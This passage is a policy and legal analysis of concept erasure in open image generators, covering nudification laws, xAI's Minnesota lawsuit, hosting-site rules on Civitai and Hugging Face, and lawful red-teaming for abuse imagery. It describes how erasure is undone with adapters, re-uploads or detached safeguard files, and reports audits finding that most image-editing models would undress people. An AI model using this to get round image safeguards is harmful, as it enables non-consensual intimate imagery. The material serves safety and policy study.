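To nudify means to alter or generate a picture so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the identifiable person.

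The definition does not mention consent, so the law also covers a woman who uses an app to make a nude picture of herself. This suits concept erasure unusually well, because a developer does not have to distinguish between wanted and unwanted pictures. But the state's lawyers accept that the definition also includes altering a photograph of a fully clothed person to show them in a small swimsuit. A model that no longer draws nudes could still do that, so a developer who had erased only nudity might still break the law.

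People whose pictures are nudified in violation of the law can sue the violator for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

The word "download" suggests that legislators meant to cover more than online services. A developer controls its own download page, and a host controls the site where it stores other people's models, so either could be liable for letting a Minnesotan download a model that nudifies pictures. It is less clear whether a developer still "owns or controls" a copy on a stranger's computer. The developer may own the copyright, but it cannot stop anyone from using the file.

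Hosts may have an additional defence. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects online services from liability for material that other people post, and House File 1606 expressly leaves that protection in place. A host could invoke it for models that its members upload. A developer that publishes its own model would have a weaker argument, because it created the model. No court is known to have applied House File 1606 to a host or a developer.

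### Whether safeguards help in Minnesota

Unlike the EU's ban, Minnesota's law makes no allowance for a developer whose safeguards are reasonable and adequate but sometimes fail. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports the view of Elon Musk's company xAI that the law imposes strict liability, meaning that a company can be liable whenever a user succeeds in making a picture, even if the company did not know about the picture or intend anyone to make it.

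For a company that runs a generator online, even a low failure rate after erasure could then be expensive. If users make 10,000 attempts to undress people and 1% succeed, the company has allowed 100 unlawful uses, with a maximum penalty of $500,000 each, or $50 million in total. Without erasure, a 90% success rate would raise the maximum to $4.5 billion. Erasure reduces the company's potential penalties but gives it no defence for the remaining failures.

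The state describes the law somewhat differently, as a rule about which features a tool may have, and notes that xAI can switch off the feature in its Grok Imagine generator. On that reading, a developer who had removed the ability from a model might comply even if the model very occasionally still produced a prohibited image. But the state has not said so, and the law sets no acceptable failure rate.

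Erasure might help a developer most by bringing its model under an exemption for tools that require a user's "technical skill". The law defines this as a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgement in directing, shaping or controlling the result. The state gives the example of editing a picture by hand in Photoshop. If, after erasure, users can nudify pictures only through substantial skilled work of their own, the developer has a good argument that the exemption applies.

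The three invented companies from the discussion of EU law show how the exemption might apply. Alder's filter would not qualify its model, because deleting a few lines of code takes no judgement about the picture. Even installing a complicated program may not count, since the definition concerns skill in shaping the output. Cedar's model is more likely to qualify, because an experienced person would have to spend a day training the model to restore the erased content. Birch's model loses its safeguard when a user loads a stranger's adapter, which takes hardly any skill. Birch could argue that the adapter makes nudifying easy, rather than its own model. The law does not specify how to treat two files that nudify pictures only when a user combines them.

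This exemption resembles the EU's limit on significant technical modifications, but a developer who does not qualify for it under Minnesota's law is liable, with no further test of the developer's safeguards.

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026 and asked two days later for an emergency order to stop the state from enforcing the law against the company. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, which suggested that the harm was not immediate.

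The US Justice Department filed a statement of interest on 18 August, which gives the federal government's view of a case between other parties. Constantin reports that the department took no position on whether to block Minnesota's law. The department argued that the law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

On 4 September, Frank also declined to block the law for the rest of the lawsuit. He again cited the delay, and found no irreparable harm to xAI and that the public interest strongly favored the state. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had already changed in Minnesota by then.

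xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October, the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, put the law on hold while the appeal continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), citing CBS Minnesota, adds that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. News reports describe the whole law as blocked, but xAI had originally asked for protection only for itself, so other developers would be unwise to assume that the order covers them. None of these rulings decides whether the law is constitutional.

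#### The free-speech objection

xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because it restricts pictures according to what they show. If the courts agree, the law has to pass strict scrutiny. Minnesota would have to show that it serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

xAI accepts that the state may fight non-consensual nude images but objects to how much else the law covers. The law has no exception for pictures with political, artistic, journalistic or medical value, and xAI gives the example of a satirical image of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. Adults cannot use the tools to make pictures of themselves. A company can be liable even if it forbids nudification and enforces that rule. xAI also argues that existing laws against publishing such images, including the Take It Down Act, restrict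 less speech.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies that Grok Imagine is a tool, and that supplying a tool is not speech. It cites rulings that treated decryption software and code for 3D-printed guns as functional rather than expressive. If that is right, the law faces at most a more lenient test, which requires that it not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The state says that people can still make the same points by editing pictures by hand, and that consenting adults can take real photographs.

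It also argues that removal laws come too late, because the harm begins when the picture is made. Someone has to find a picture before they can report it, and more than half of victims do not know who made theirs. This is a strong argument that the Take It Down Act is not enough, since it does nothing about unpublished pictures.

The state's answer on satire is weaker. Its lawyers say the law fully exempts parody because it covers only realistic pictures. But they also say that anyone who wants an image of the shirtless politician should make it without automatic tools, which would be unnecessary if the image were exempt. Viewers can recognise a scene as a joke and still believe the chest is the politician's own.

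On strict liability, the state argues that xAI can identify misuse, citing the company's own figures for 2026: 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and 244 arrests. That argument does not apply to the developer of a downloadable model, who does not see what users do with it at home. Such a developer could also argue that publishing weights is closer to publishing information than running a service is, although the ruling on gun code would weaken that argument. No court is known to have decided whether the First Amendment protects releasing an image generator's weights.

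xAI also faces a procedural difficulty. Because it challenged the whole law before the state had enforced it, it has to show that the unconstitutional uses of the law are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. The legitimate ones include blocking child sexual abuse material (CSAM) made from photographs of real children, which the First Amendment does not protect.

### Unfair practices and product liability

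A developer's safeguards could also matter under older, more general laws. The Take It Down Act preserves the FTC's other powers, including its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The FTC could argue that releasing a generator without cheap and effective safeguards meets that test. The developer could answer that the person who made the picture caused the injury, or that erasure would have spoiled too many lawful pictures.

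Deception may be easier to prove. If a company advertises that its model cannot produce nudity, but its own tests show that a small adapter restores the ability, the claim is misleading. A developer would therefore face much less legal risk by reporting its test results accurately than by exaggerating how well erasure works.

Victims can also sue. On 7 July 2026, lawyers for a group of people whose childhood photographs had been used to make abuse images added Stability AI to a class action against xAI in California. According to the law firm Lieff Cabraser, the complaint alleges that Stability AI trained early models on CSAM and released them without adequate safeguards, and that other companies then built nudifying apps on them. It also alleges that Stability AI removed stronger restrictions from its next release after they proved unpopular. The claims rest on state law and two federal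 laws, one of them an anti-trafficking law.

The plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations. Stability AI did loosen the filter on its training data between versions 2.0 and 2.1 of Stable Diffusion, but the plaintiffs also have to connect the company's choices to the images of them. If the apps ran on a version from before 2.0, loosening the filter cannot have caused those images, although the earlier version's lack of safeguards might have.

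A product liability claim would challenge the model's design. In many states, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have made it safer. Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* lists strict liability among the claims in a class action by children against xAI. In a case that Minnesota's lawyers cite, a federal court in Florida concluded in 2025 that an AI chatbot app could be a product for this purpose. A free file of weights is less like an ordinary product than an app is, and no court is known to have decided how these rules apply to such a file.

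If a court treated weights as a product, the release date would matter. Gandikota and colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion in 2023, so a plaintiff could hardly fault a company for not using it on a model released in 2022. The plaintiff could point to data filtering, which was already available, or ask why the company kept offering the old version after erasure became possible. The developer of a model released in 2026 would have to explain why it did not use erasure, or why it chose a method that researchers had already shown how to reverse. In a case about CSAM, legal limits on testing would make it harder for either side to measure directly what erasure had prevented.

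## Model-hosting sites and their rules

Open image generators spread partly through hosting sites, where anyone can upload a model or adapter for others to download. Two of the most popular are Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind, and Civitai, which specialises in image generation. Both also let visitors run some models on the site's servers, so they sometimes operate models as well as host them. A host could require concept erasure before listing a model, or alter the model itself, as Civitai has tried to do. But the same site may distribute adapters that undo the erasure.

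### Adapters that reproduce real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four in five of the models were LoRAs. The count relies on uploaders' own tags, but an initial check showed that almost all models with the tag were for making realistic pictures of an identifiable person.

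Some of those people were not famous. More than 1,000 of the models carried tags linking the person to Instagram, and one of these people had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of the 100 most-downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups.

A few people did much of the uploading. One account shared 975 of these models, while about half of the 2,804 accounts involved shared only one. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the most active accounts could slow the supply. Tips from other users were probably not the main motive, since they came to only about $1,500 across all the models.

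The researchers then manually examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on both sites. They judged that 2,081 were meant to depict real people, 96% of them women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these and Hugging Face 197. Interest in Flux grew quickly after its release in August 2024, and by December, 44% of the Flux LoRAs uploaded to Civitai depicted real people.

Some uploaders said they had made such adapters with as few as 20 pictures, and an online tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, a high-end card for a home computer. Hawkins and colleagues did not test these claims. They also generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so the download figures do not show how many people made sexual images. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", but only 0.2% carried "nude". Civitai already banned sexual pictures of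 real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid the more explicit tag.

### Why an erased base model is not enough

Suppose a hosting site accepts a base model only if its developer has erased nudity from it. Someone who downloads that model alone may find it hard to make a nude picture. But the same site offers an adapter that reproduces a particular woman's face and another that restores the erased nudity, and the user can load both. Erasing nudity doesn't stop the first adapter, because the woman's likeness comes from that adapter's training pictures.

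A site could test every adapter separately and still miss the danger of combining them. If a site hosted 1,000 adapters for faces and 50 that restore nudity, users could choose from 50,000 pairs. Civitai distributed both kinds for the Flux family of models. Among the Flux adapters that Hawkins and colleagues examined there, 1,085 depicted real people and 164 had names that advertised sexual content, with some adapters in both groups.

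Even if the developer of the base model has done everything it can, only the host decides which adapters to offer alongside the model, and the host can see their names, tags, sample pictures and download figures. If the host knows that its members use an erased model mainly with adapters that reverse the erasure, it cannot reasonably rely on the developer's test results to show that the host has dealt with the risk.

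### What the written rules require

Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual content used for harassment or created without explicit consent. It also bans underage nudity and any sexual content involving minors. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material. ConductAtlas' archived copy, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, shows this wording in August 2026.

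It is unclear when Hugging Face added the duty to take appropriate steps. The archived policy is dated 10 April 2025, but Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, presented the duty as new in November 2025. Hugging Face may have added the clause without changing the date, or the regulator may have announced it months later.

Civitai's rules have changed more often. In 2024, it banned tools advertised for nudifying real people in real photographs. Thorn, the child-protection nonprofit, objected that people could use nudifying tools on pictures of children no matter how the tools were advertised. By January 2025, according to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (2025), Civitai had banned any model or tool designed to remove clothing from anyone, real or invented. In May 2025, it banned all models that reproduce real people's likenesses.

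| Subject | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sexual content | Allowed with consent; uploaders can add a tag that displays a warning | Allowed, with more banned themes since April 2025 |
| Real people | No sexual content without explicit consent | No models of real people since May 2025 |
| Minors | No nudity or sexual content | No sexual content and no photorealistic depictions of any kind |
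| Uploaders' duties | Take appropriate steps against use for child sexual exploitation material | Follow the site's rules; no required child-safety statement as of April 2025 |
| Safeguards in the weights | Could count as an appropriate step | Not required for downloads as of April 2025 |

Hugging Face's duty comes closest to requiring a safeguard in the weights. A developer could cite erasing nudity from a model, or filtering its training data, as an appropriate step. But the clause sets no standard for how well the step has to work and gives no advantage to developers who do more. It also covers only child sexual exploitation and terrorist material. Someone who uploads a model that readily undresses adults has to follow the rule on consent, but has no similar duty to reduce the risk of misuse.

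The consent rule also works better for pictures than for models. A nude picture of a woman who never agreed to it plainly breaks the rule. An adapter that reproduces her face can also make ordinary portraits, so its uploader can argue that it is not sexual content. Civitai had a similar gap until May 2025. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploaders could offer models of real people if the sample pictures were not suggestive.

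*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) reports that Civitai was exploring whether to use developers' safety information in deciding which models to accept, which would give uploaders a reason to add safeguards. One idea was to make developers confirm that they had cleaned their training data. Civitai worried that publishing such information could guide abusers to the models without safeguards. A site can avoid that by collecting the answers before approval and keeping them private, but it would still need a way to check them.

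GitHub, a site where programmers share code, judges projects by their purpose instead. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans projects that are designed for making CSAM or NCII or that encourage it. GitHub considers how a project's maker has configured and marketed it. Under such a rule, erasure could help show that a developer had a lawful purpose, much as it could in a British criminal case. It would help very little if the project page also explained how to undo the erasure.

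### Civitai's semi-permeable membranes

Besides writing rules, Civitai has applied a form of concept erasure to models that other people made. It first tried this in December 2023, after the news site 404 Media investigated abusive images. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes an embedding that Civitai added to its own generator to block sexual images of minors. An embedding is a set of learned numbers that steers a model as a word in the prompt would.

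In April 2024, Civitai joined Safety by Design, a set of voluntary commitments that Thorn and All Tech Is Human organised. Companies that joined promised to assess whether their own models can produce abuse imagery, and to minimise their hosting of other people's models that can. Hugging Face's name appears beside Civitai's on the cover of Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which sets out the recommended measures, but Hugging Face is not among the 11 companies in Thorn's later progress report.

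Civitai announced that month that it could retroactively remove the concept of children from widely used open models. Stability AI had addressed the combination problem by removing sexual content from its training data instead, as Black Forest Labs later did for FLUX.2. Removing the concept of children benefited Civitai commercially because it left adult content in place. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, the share of adult content on the site rose from 41% to 80% between January 2023 and December 2024.

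#### How the technique works

Civitai used semi-permeable membranes (SPMs), a technique from *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*. An SPM is a very small adapter that suppresses one concept and is meant to let everything else through. In each layer where it operates, it changes the calculation to:

output = W x + (a · x) b

x is the list of numbers entering the layer, and W is the layer's original grid of weights, which stays the same. The adapter adds two lists of numbers, a and b. Multiplying a by x gives a single number, a · x, that measures how strongly the input relates to the unwanted concept. This number sets the strength of the correction b, which steers the picture away from the concept. It should be close to zero for a prompt about a lighthouse, so the picture hardly changes, and much larger for a prompt about the unwanted concept.

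An SPM trained on one model can also work on models descended from it. This suits a host like Civitai, whose members have uploaded thousands of variations on a few base models. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) reports that Civitai trained several SPMs on different concepts and merged them into one.

#### Where Civitai used it

At first, Civitai used SPMs only for models running on its own servers. Customers cannot detach these adapters there, so they are about as hard to bypass as a runtime filter on a company's website. Civitai also stopped offering some models for download and let people use them only on its servers.

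Portnoff concluded in 2024 that this did not fully meet Civitai's commitment. To meet it, Civitai would have to build the same protection, where necessary, into the models that people could download, and protect or remove every version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which researchers had confirmed could produce abuse imagery. In autumn 2024, Civitai reported that it had made no further progress because other work had taken priority. By early 2025, it had tried the approach on one series of models and was testing it on the rest of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family.

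By January 2025, Civitai had removed 198 models that it found could produce abuse imagery, and had restored 15 of them with added safeguards. By April, it had removed 282 but still restored only 15, evidently finding it easier to delete a model than to repair it.

Civitai also had no system for testing models before listing them. It considered running each upload on an isolated set of processors with fixed prompts and automatically scanning the resulting images, but said it lacked the hardware to do this for every model. It relied on members' reports and on checks of names, tags and sample images. A host that does not know what a model can generate cannot tell whether the model needs erasure or whether an erasure has worked.

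#### What the results show

Civitai's published figures do not include a residual rate for models with SPMs. Between joining the commitments and January 2025, Civitai detected 252,511 prompts that broke its rules, or 0.027% of all requests, which implies more than 900 million requests. Reviewers also confirmed 178 generated images as CSAM. Because Civitai used SPMs together with prompt filters and image detectors, and the detectors were only 75% to 80% accurate, the figures cannot show how many abusive images the SPMs prevented. Thorn did not verify the figures.

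Academic tests give some reason to doubt SPM, which was among the weakest methods in comparisons by Komaei Koma and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Those tests concerned nudity, and Civitai's own SPMs may have worked better on depictions of children. Still, the results support using SPMs as one of several protections on a company's servers, and suggest they would be weak as the only protection in a downloaded model.

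Users could also have avoided SPMs if Civitai had extended them to downloads. If the SPM were a separate file, they could leave it out. If Civitai merged it into the weights, they could get the original model from another site. The safeguard would mainly protect people from generating such images by accident, or deter those unwilling to look elsewhere.

By November 2025, Civitai was describing SPMs as part of an earlier system. "It worked. Mostly," according to *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), the company's account of its moderation. Engineers had to write and release a fix for every new form of misuse, which took days. Civitai had since shifted its emphasis to text and image scanning, detection of real people, Thorn's tools for finding CSAM, and ratings by its members. Its list of current measures does not include SPMs. The change was sensible for content on Civitai's own site, where it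 can update a scanner in hours, but scanning does nothing about pictures that people make at home with a downloaded model.

Civitai's experience gives limited support to treating erasure as due diligence. Thorn accepted SPMs as a suitable measure, but having them work on some of Civitai's servers was not enough to meet the company's commitment. Thorn judged that commitment by which models had SPMs and whether anyone had tested what those models could do.

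### Pressure from payment companies

Civitai adopted its strictest rules on real people after pressure from its payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that in April 2025 the site banned several kinds of sexual content. It also stopped people from earning money with content depicting real people and made such content harder to find.

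The complete ban on real people's likenesses followed in May. Civitai attributed it partly to new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. In its notice to members, Civitai said it had to comply to remain widely accessible and keep offering creators ways to earn money. It also said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent that might eventually allow some of these models to return.

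The ban makes the host's job simpler because moderators only have to recognise that a model depicts a real person. They no longer have to decide whether it is for portraits or pornography, or whether the person agreed to it. But the rule also excludes an actor who wants to share a model of his own face.

Payment companies had more immediate influence than most regulators, because a site that cannot take card payments may not survive. Civitai wrote that it had doubted it would ever get standard payment processing. In October 2025, it launched a separate service, Civitai Green, with the payment company Stripe, and credited this to its improved moderation. It said the companies checking its compliance could see how much control it had over content and how quickly it could adapt. Both concern how the site is run, and Civitai mentioned no requirement to erase anything from downloadable weights.

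### Removed models on other sites

Banning models from one site does not remove them from the internet. By July 2025, people had re-uploaded to Hugging Face more than 5,000 models of real people that Civitai had removed, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Seven months earlier, Hawkins and colleagues had found 197 such models on Hugging Face. They counted only Stable Diffusion and Flux models and left out rarely used ones, so the two figures cannot measure the increase precisely.

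More than a week after that report, many of the models were still available. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens whose names or folders made their sexual purpose obvious, and these seem to break Hugging Face's own rule on consent. Hugging Face therefore needed only to enforce its existing rule to act against them.

A host can automatically block exact copies of a file it has already removed. Civitai keeps hashes of problematic models, blocks new uploads that match and searches its existing collection every day. But a small change to a file changes its hash, and a private list protects only the site that keeps it. Thorn has created a list that companies can share, but it covers models optimised for CSAM, so an adapter that reproduces an adult woman's face would not belong on it.

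Re-uploading also weakens the case for having hosts require erasure. If Civitai replaced a model with a safer version, anyone who had saved the original could upload it to another site. A shared rule among hosts would work better than one site's policy, but it would not cover private forums.

### Australia's rules for hosts

Australia's online safety rules cover model-hosting sites. The mandatory standard for "designated internet services" has a category for "model distribution platforms". A service falls into this category if it lets users upload machine learning models and one of its purposes is to make such models available, so a site does not have to specialise in models to qualify.

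GitHub has disputed that it belongs in this category. In correspondence in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), it argues that it did not design its site to distribute models, which are typically several gigabytes. GitHub normally blocks files larger than 100 mebibytes (about 105 megabytes), although it offers a separate service for bigger ones. Its argument is reasonable for complete models but less convincing for adapters, some of which fit within the limit.

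Hugging Face changed its terms after Australia's eSafety Commissioner raised concerns about its compliance. According to eSafety, Australians had downloaded models from hosting sites such as Hugging Face and used them to make abuse images, including images of real children. The new terms require every account holder to reduce the risk that their uploads will be misused in this way. If Hugging Face learns of a breach, whether from a report or its own checks, it must enforce the terms or it could face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

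This arrangement gives both the uploader and the host a duty. An uploader who erased nudity from a base model could cite that as a step to reduce risk. Someone uploading an adapter that reverses the erasure would struggle to name any such step, and Hugging Face would have to act once it knew about the file. The host's duty to enforce its terms depends on what it knows, as British hosts' protection does, so a host that rarely looks for abusive models may have less to enforce. Knowledge a host gains from its own safety work also counts under the rules, which could even discourage it from looking, unless the regulator treats a lack of checks as a failure in itself.

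A separate Australian code, eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), covers other material, including pornography. It requires a risk assessment from most high-impact services that generate such material, but not from model distribution platforms, which have their own list of measures. That distinction makes sense if a host only stores files, but less so if visitors can also use the models on its site.

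### Models that visitors can run on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million Spaces, which are web pages where visitors can try a model without installing it. Visitors do not control the software, so the page's builder can add a filter that they cannot delete. AI Forensics, which found that seven of nine leading image-editing models would undress a person, also examined whether Spaces had such filters.

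Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces, which are apps hosted on Hugging Face, for each of 14 kinds of generation. They used a language model to read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% had code to check what the model produced, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The audit covered code written by the Spaces' creators, so it would not have detected a separate filter run by Hugging Face.

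The researchers tested the nine image-editing models with a picture of an AI-generated person and a single plain request, and did not try to get around any safeguard. Seven complied. Effective erasure in those seven would have made a difference, because a visitor to a Space normally cannot retrain the model or load an adapter unless the Space's creator allows it.

To find out what people wanted from such pages, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week, they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. About 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. The model classified 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, as targeting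 a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a minimum because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. But the figure could also be too high, because every request failed and frustrated visitors may have rephrased the same request several times. The researchers recorded nothing that would let them count individual visitors, and they could not tell how many of the people in the pictures were real. Even so, the results make it hard for a host to treat this misuse as rare or unforeseeable.

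Hugging Face could require filters on image-editing Spaces without asking developers to change their models' weights. It could also refuse to run models that fail a simple test, while still offering them for download. That would protect people from visitors who rely on a ready-made web page, but not from those who download the model and run it themselves.

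## Lawful testing and what it can prove

The most direct way to test whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is to prompt it for some, but in Britain making such an image is a crime, even for someone on a safety team. In the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (November 2025), the Home Office acknowledged that developers therefore cannot find out when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked. A developer that has erased nudity from a model can count how many nude adults it still generates, but cannot lawfully test whether it still produces CSAM.

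Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is easier to test for than CSAM because testers can use invented adults or volunteers who have agreed to the pictures, while no one's consent can make a test for CSAM lawful.

### The British testing defence

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution. It covers tests of whether someone made or adapted a model to create prohibited material, and whether a model can create it. An earlier version of the bill covered only investigations of generators made for CSAM. The wider wording matters for concept erasure because a developer who erases nudity from a general design tool needs to test a model that nobody built for abuse.

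The Act does not say who can become an authorised tester. When the UK government announced the measure, it named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). The Home Office memorandum adds that ministers could authorise officials in their own or other departments. Parliament would not vote on individual authorisations.

The defence can cover most of the offences a tester might commit. For England and Wales, the list includes making, sharing and possessing indecent photographs of children, possessing a CSAM generator, and creating, requesting or sharing intimate images of adults without consent. It also includes offences involving extreme pornography and "paedophile manuals". Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar lists.

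The list leaves out the section 99 offence of making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images, which could affect tests of erased models. If a tester trains an adapter to see whether erased nudity comes back, the adapter might fall under that section. The risk is probably small, because a reasonable person would see that the adapter was for testing, and the tester could show that it never left the laboratory. Ministers can add offences to the list if this proves to be a problem.

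Authorisation can come with conditions, and ministers can change, suspend or withdraw it. They can also charge fees to recover costs and make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break a condition. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that the minister Lord Hanson promised the House of Lords "strict mandatory operational safeguards". The government also said it would bring together experts to work out how to protect sensitive data, stop illegal images from leaking and look after the researchers' wellbeing.

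Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it only lets ministers create the defence by regulations. They do not appear to have made any by early December 2026, and both Houses of Parliament would have to approve a draft first. Until ministers make regulations, a developer who generates CSAM to test a model cannot rely on this defence. The new offence on CSAM generators has a separate defence for acts meant to prevent or investigate crime, but it does not cover the images a generator produces.

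Even after ministers make the regulations, section 111 will not require any developer to test a model or publish the results. Passing an authorised test will not protect the developer from liability either, because the defence covers what testers do during the test.

### The EU exception

The EU's ban on AI systems that produce CSAM has its own exception for testing. Recital 13 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 says the ban should not prevent the use of a system where a "without right" defence applies under national law. The phrase comes from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which requires member states to punish certain acts when people commit them "without right". Someone with a lawful reason under national law, such as a police officer investigating a crime, is not acting without right.

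The recital gives red-teaming and evaluation as examples of legitimate use, provided that their purpose is to assess whether a system complies with the ban. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail, as a hostile user might. A developer checking its own model before release fits the recital's condition well. An academic comparing ten erasure methods fits it less well, because the purpose is to learn about the methods rather than to check one system's compliance.

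A recital cannot create a defence in national criminal law. A German laboratory, for instance, would need one in German law, which punishes generating, possessing and distributing CSAM, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026). If it sent its results to colleagues in another member state, those colleagues would need a defence there too. Testers can avoid some of this risk by sharing only counts and deleting or reporting any illegal image as the local authorities direct.

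The EU expects safeguards that "demonstrably" prevent CSAM or make it sufficiently unlikely, but the most direct way to demonstrate this may be a crime where the developer works. A fair regulator would have to accept indirect evidence, at least until national law clearly protects testers.

### Legal risk in the United States

American testers face a different uncertainty because they cannot know in advance whether the Constitution will protect the images a model produces. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, explains that some generated images of this kind are protected speech, while others, including fake pornographic images of teenage girls, are not.

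An October 2026 ruling does little to help companies that test their image generators. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes *United States v. Anderegg*, in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects a person who privately keeps AI-generated child abuse images at home, as long as they show no real person and never leave the house. A company keeps its test images on its own servers, where several employees may have access to them, and its model may have learned from photographs of real children. The judge also invited the Supreme Court to reconsider the precedents behind the decision.

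State law can't protect testers from federal liability. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but stricter federal laws still apply, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. In the same article, Pfefferkorn says red teams work "with one hand tied behind their backs" and calls for a narrow federal safe harbour. She argues in a New York Times opinion piece, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, that the law doesn't distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, which scares companies away from testing.

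A Senate bill from Senators Cornyn and Andy Kim addresses the screening of training data for CSAM. Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training data* reports that the bill would give legal protection to companies that follow its guidelines in good faith. Screening involves finding images that already exist, so this protection would not cover someone who tests a finished model by prompting it for new ones. No bill to protect such testers is known to be before Congress.

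Companies can also close the accounts of outside researchers who test their commercial services. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven leading developers and found that none fully protected independent research. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download and test them without an account. But criminal law still applies, and outsiders can usually start testing only after release.

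### Substitute tests

Because of these laws, testers mostly look for evidence they can collect lawfully. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a paper from an industry group, recommends testing with lawful stand-ins and related scenarios, chosen with help from child-safety and legal experts. The group accepts that these limits reduce what testing can reveal.

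#### Adult content and children, tested separately

A tester can measure how often a model produces adult nudity and, in a separate test, how often it draws recognisable children. Both tests can use lawful pictures. If the model never succeeds at one of these tasks, it probably lacks something it would need to produce CSAM. This approach suits models with nudity erased, because the tester can measure what the developer tried to remove.

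A good result on prompts about adults doesn't prove that erasure works for prompts about children, because erasure often fails for prompts that differ from the ones the developer had in mind. A nudity detector can also miss sexually explicit images that don't show the body parts it counts.

If the model can draw both children and adult nudity, the results are harder to interpret. Suppose it draws a child in 90% of attempts and adult nudity in 20%. The product of those rates, 18%, does not estimate how often the model would combine the two. The true rate might be higher, because image generators can combine things they learned separately. It might also be close to zero if the developer has trained the model to avoid the combination but still draw each part separately. Separate tests would not detect that safeguard, so the developer would get no credit for it.

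Testing a harmless combination, such as the child wearing glasses in the study by Creţu and colleagues, comes closer to the real question. But a developer has no reason to suppress such pictures, so success with them does not show whether a safeguard against abuse imagery works.

#### Measurements inside the model

Someone with the weights can test how a model processes a word without generating an image. In a model edited with Unified Concept Editing (UCE), for example, a tester can pass the vector for "nudity" through the edited layers and check whether the result matches that of an empty prompt. The calculation is quick and exact.

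However, the test checks only the route to the content that the developer closed. UCE works by shrinking the difference that the test measures, so a UCE model should do very well on it, even though learned inputs often bring the erased content back. Measurements inside a model are more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. If the layers still respond strongly to the word, the erasure has probably not worked, but a weak response may only mean that the model can still produce the content in another way.

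Testers who run the model but stop just before it turns its numbers into a picture would still risk breaking the law in Britain, where laws on abusive images often cover data that can be converted into an image.

#### Automated classifiers

Software can check generated images for nudity and estimate the age of anyone shown. It can process far more images than people can, and it spares them from looking at disturbing ones. In a test using only lawful requests, it can also flag images that are more objectionable than the tester intended.

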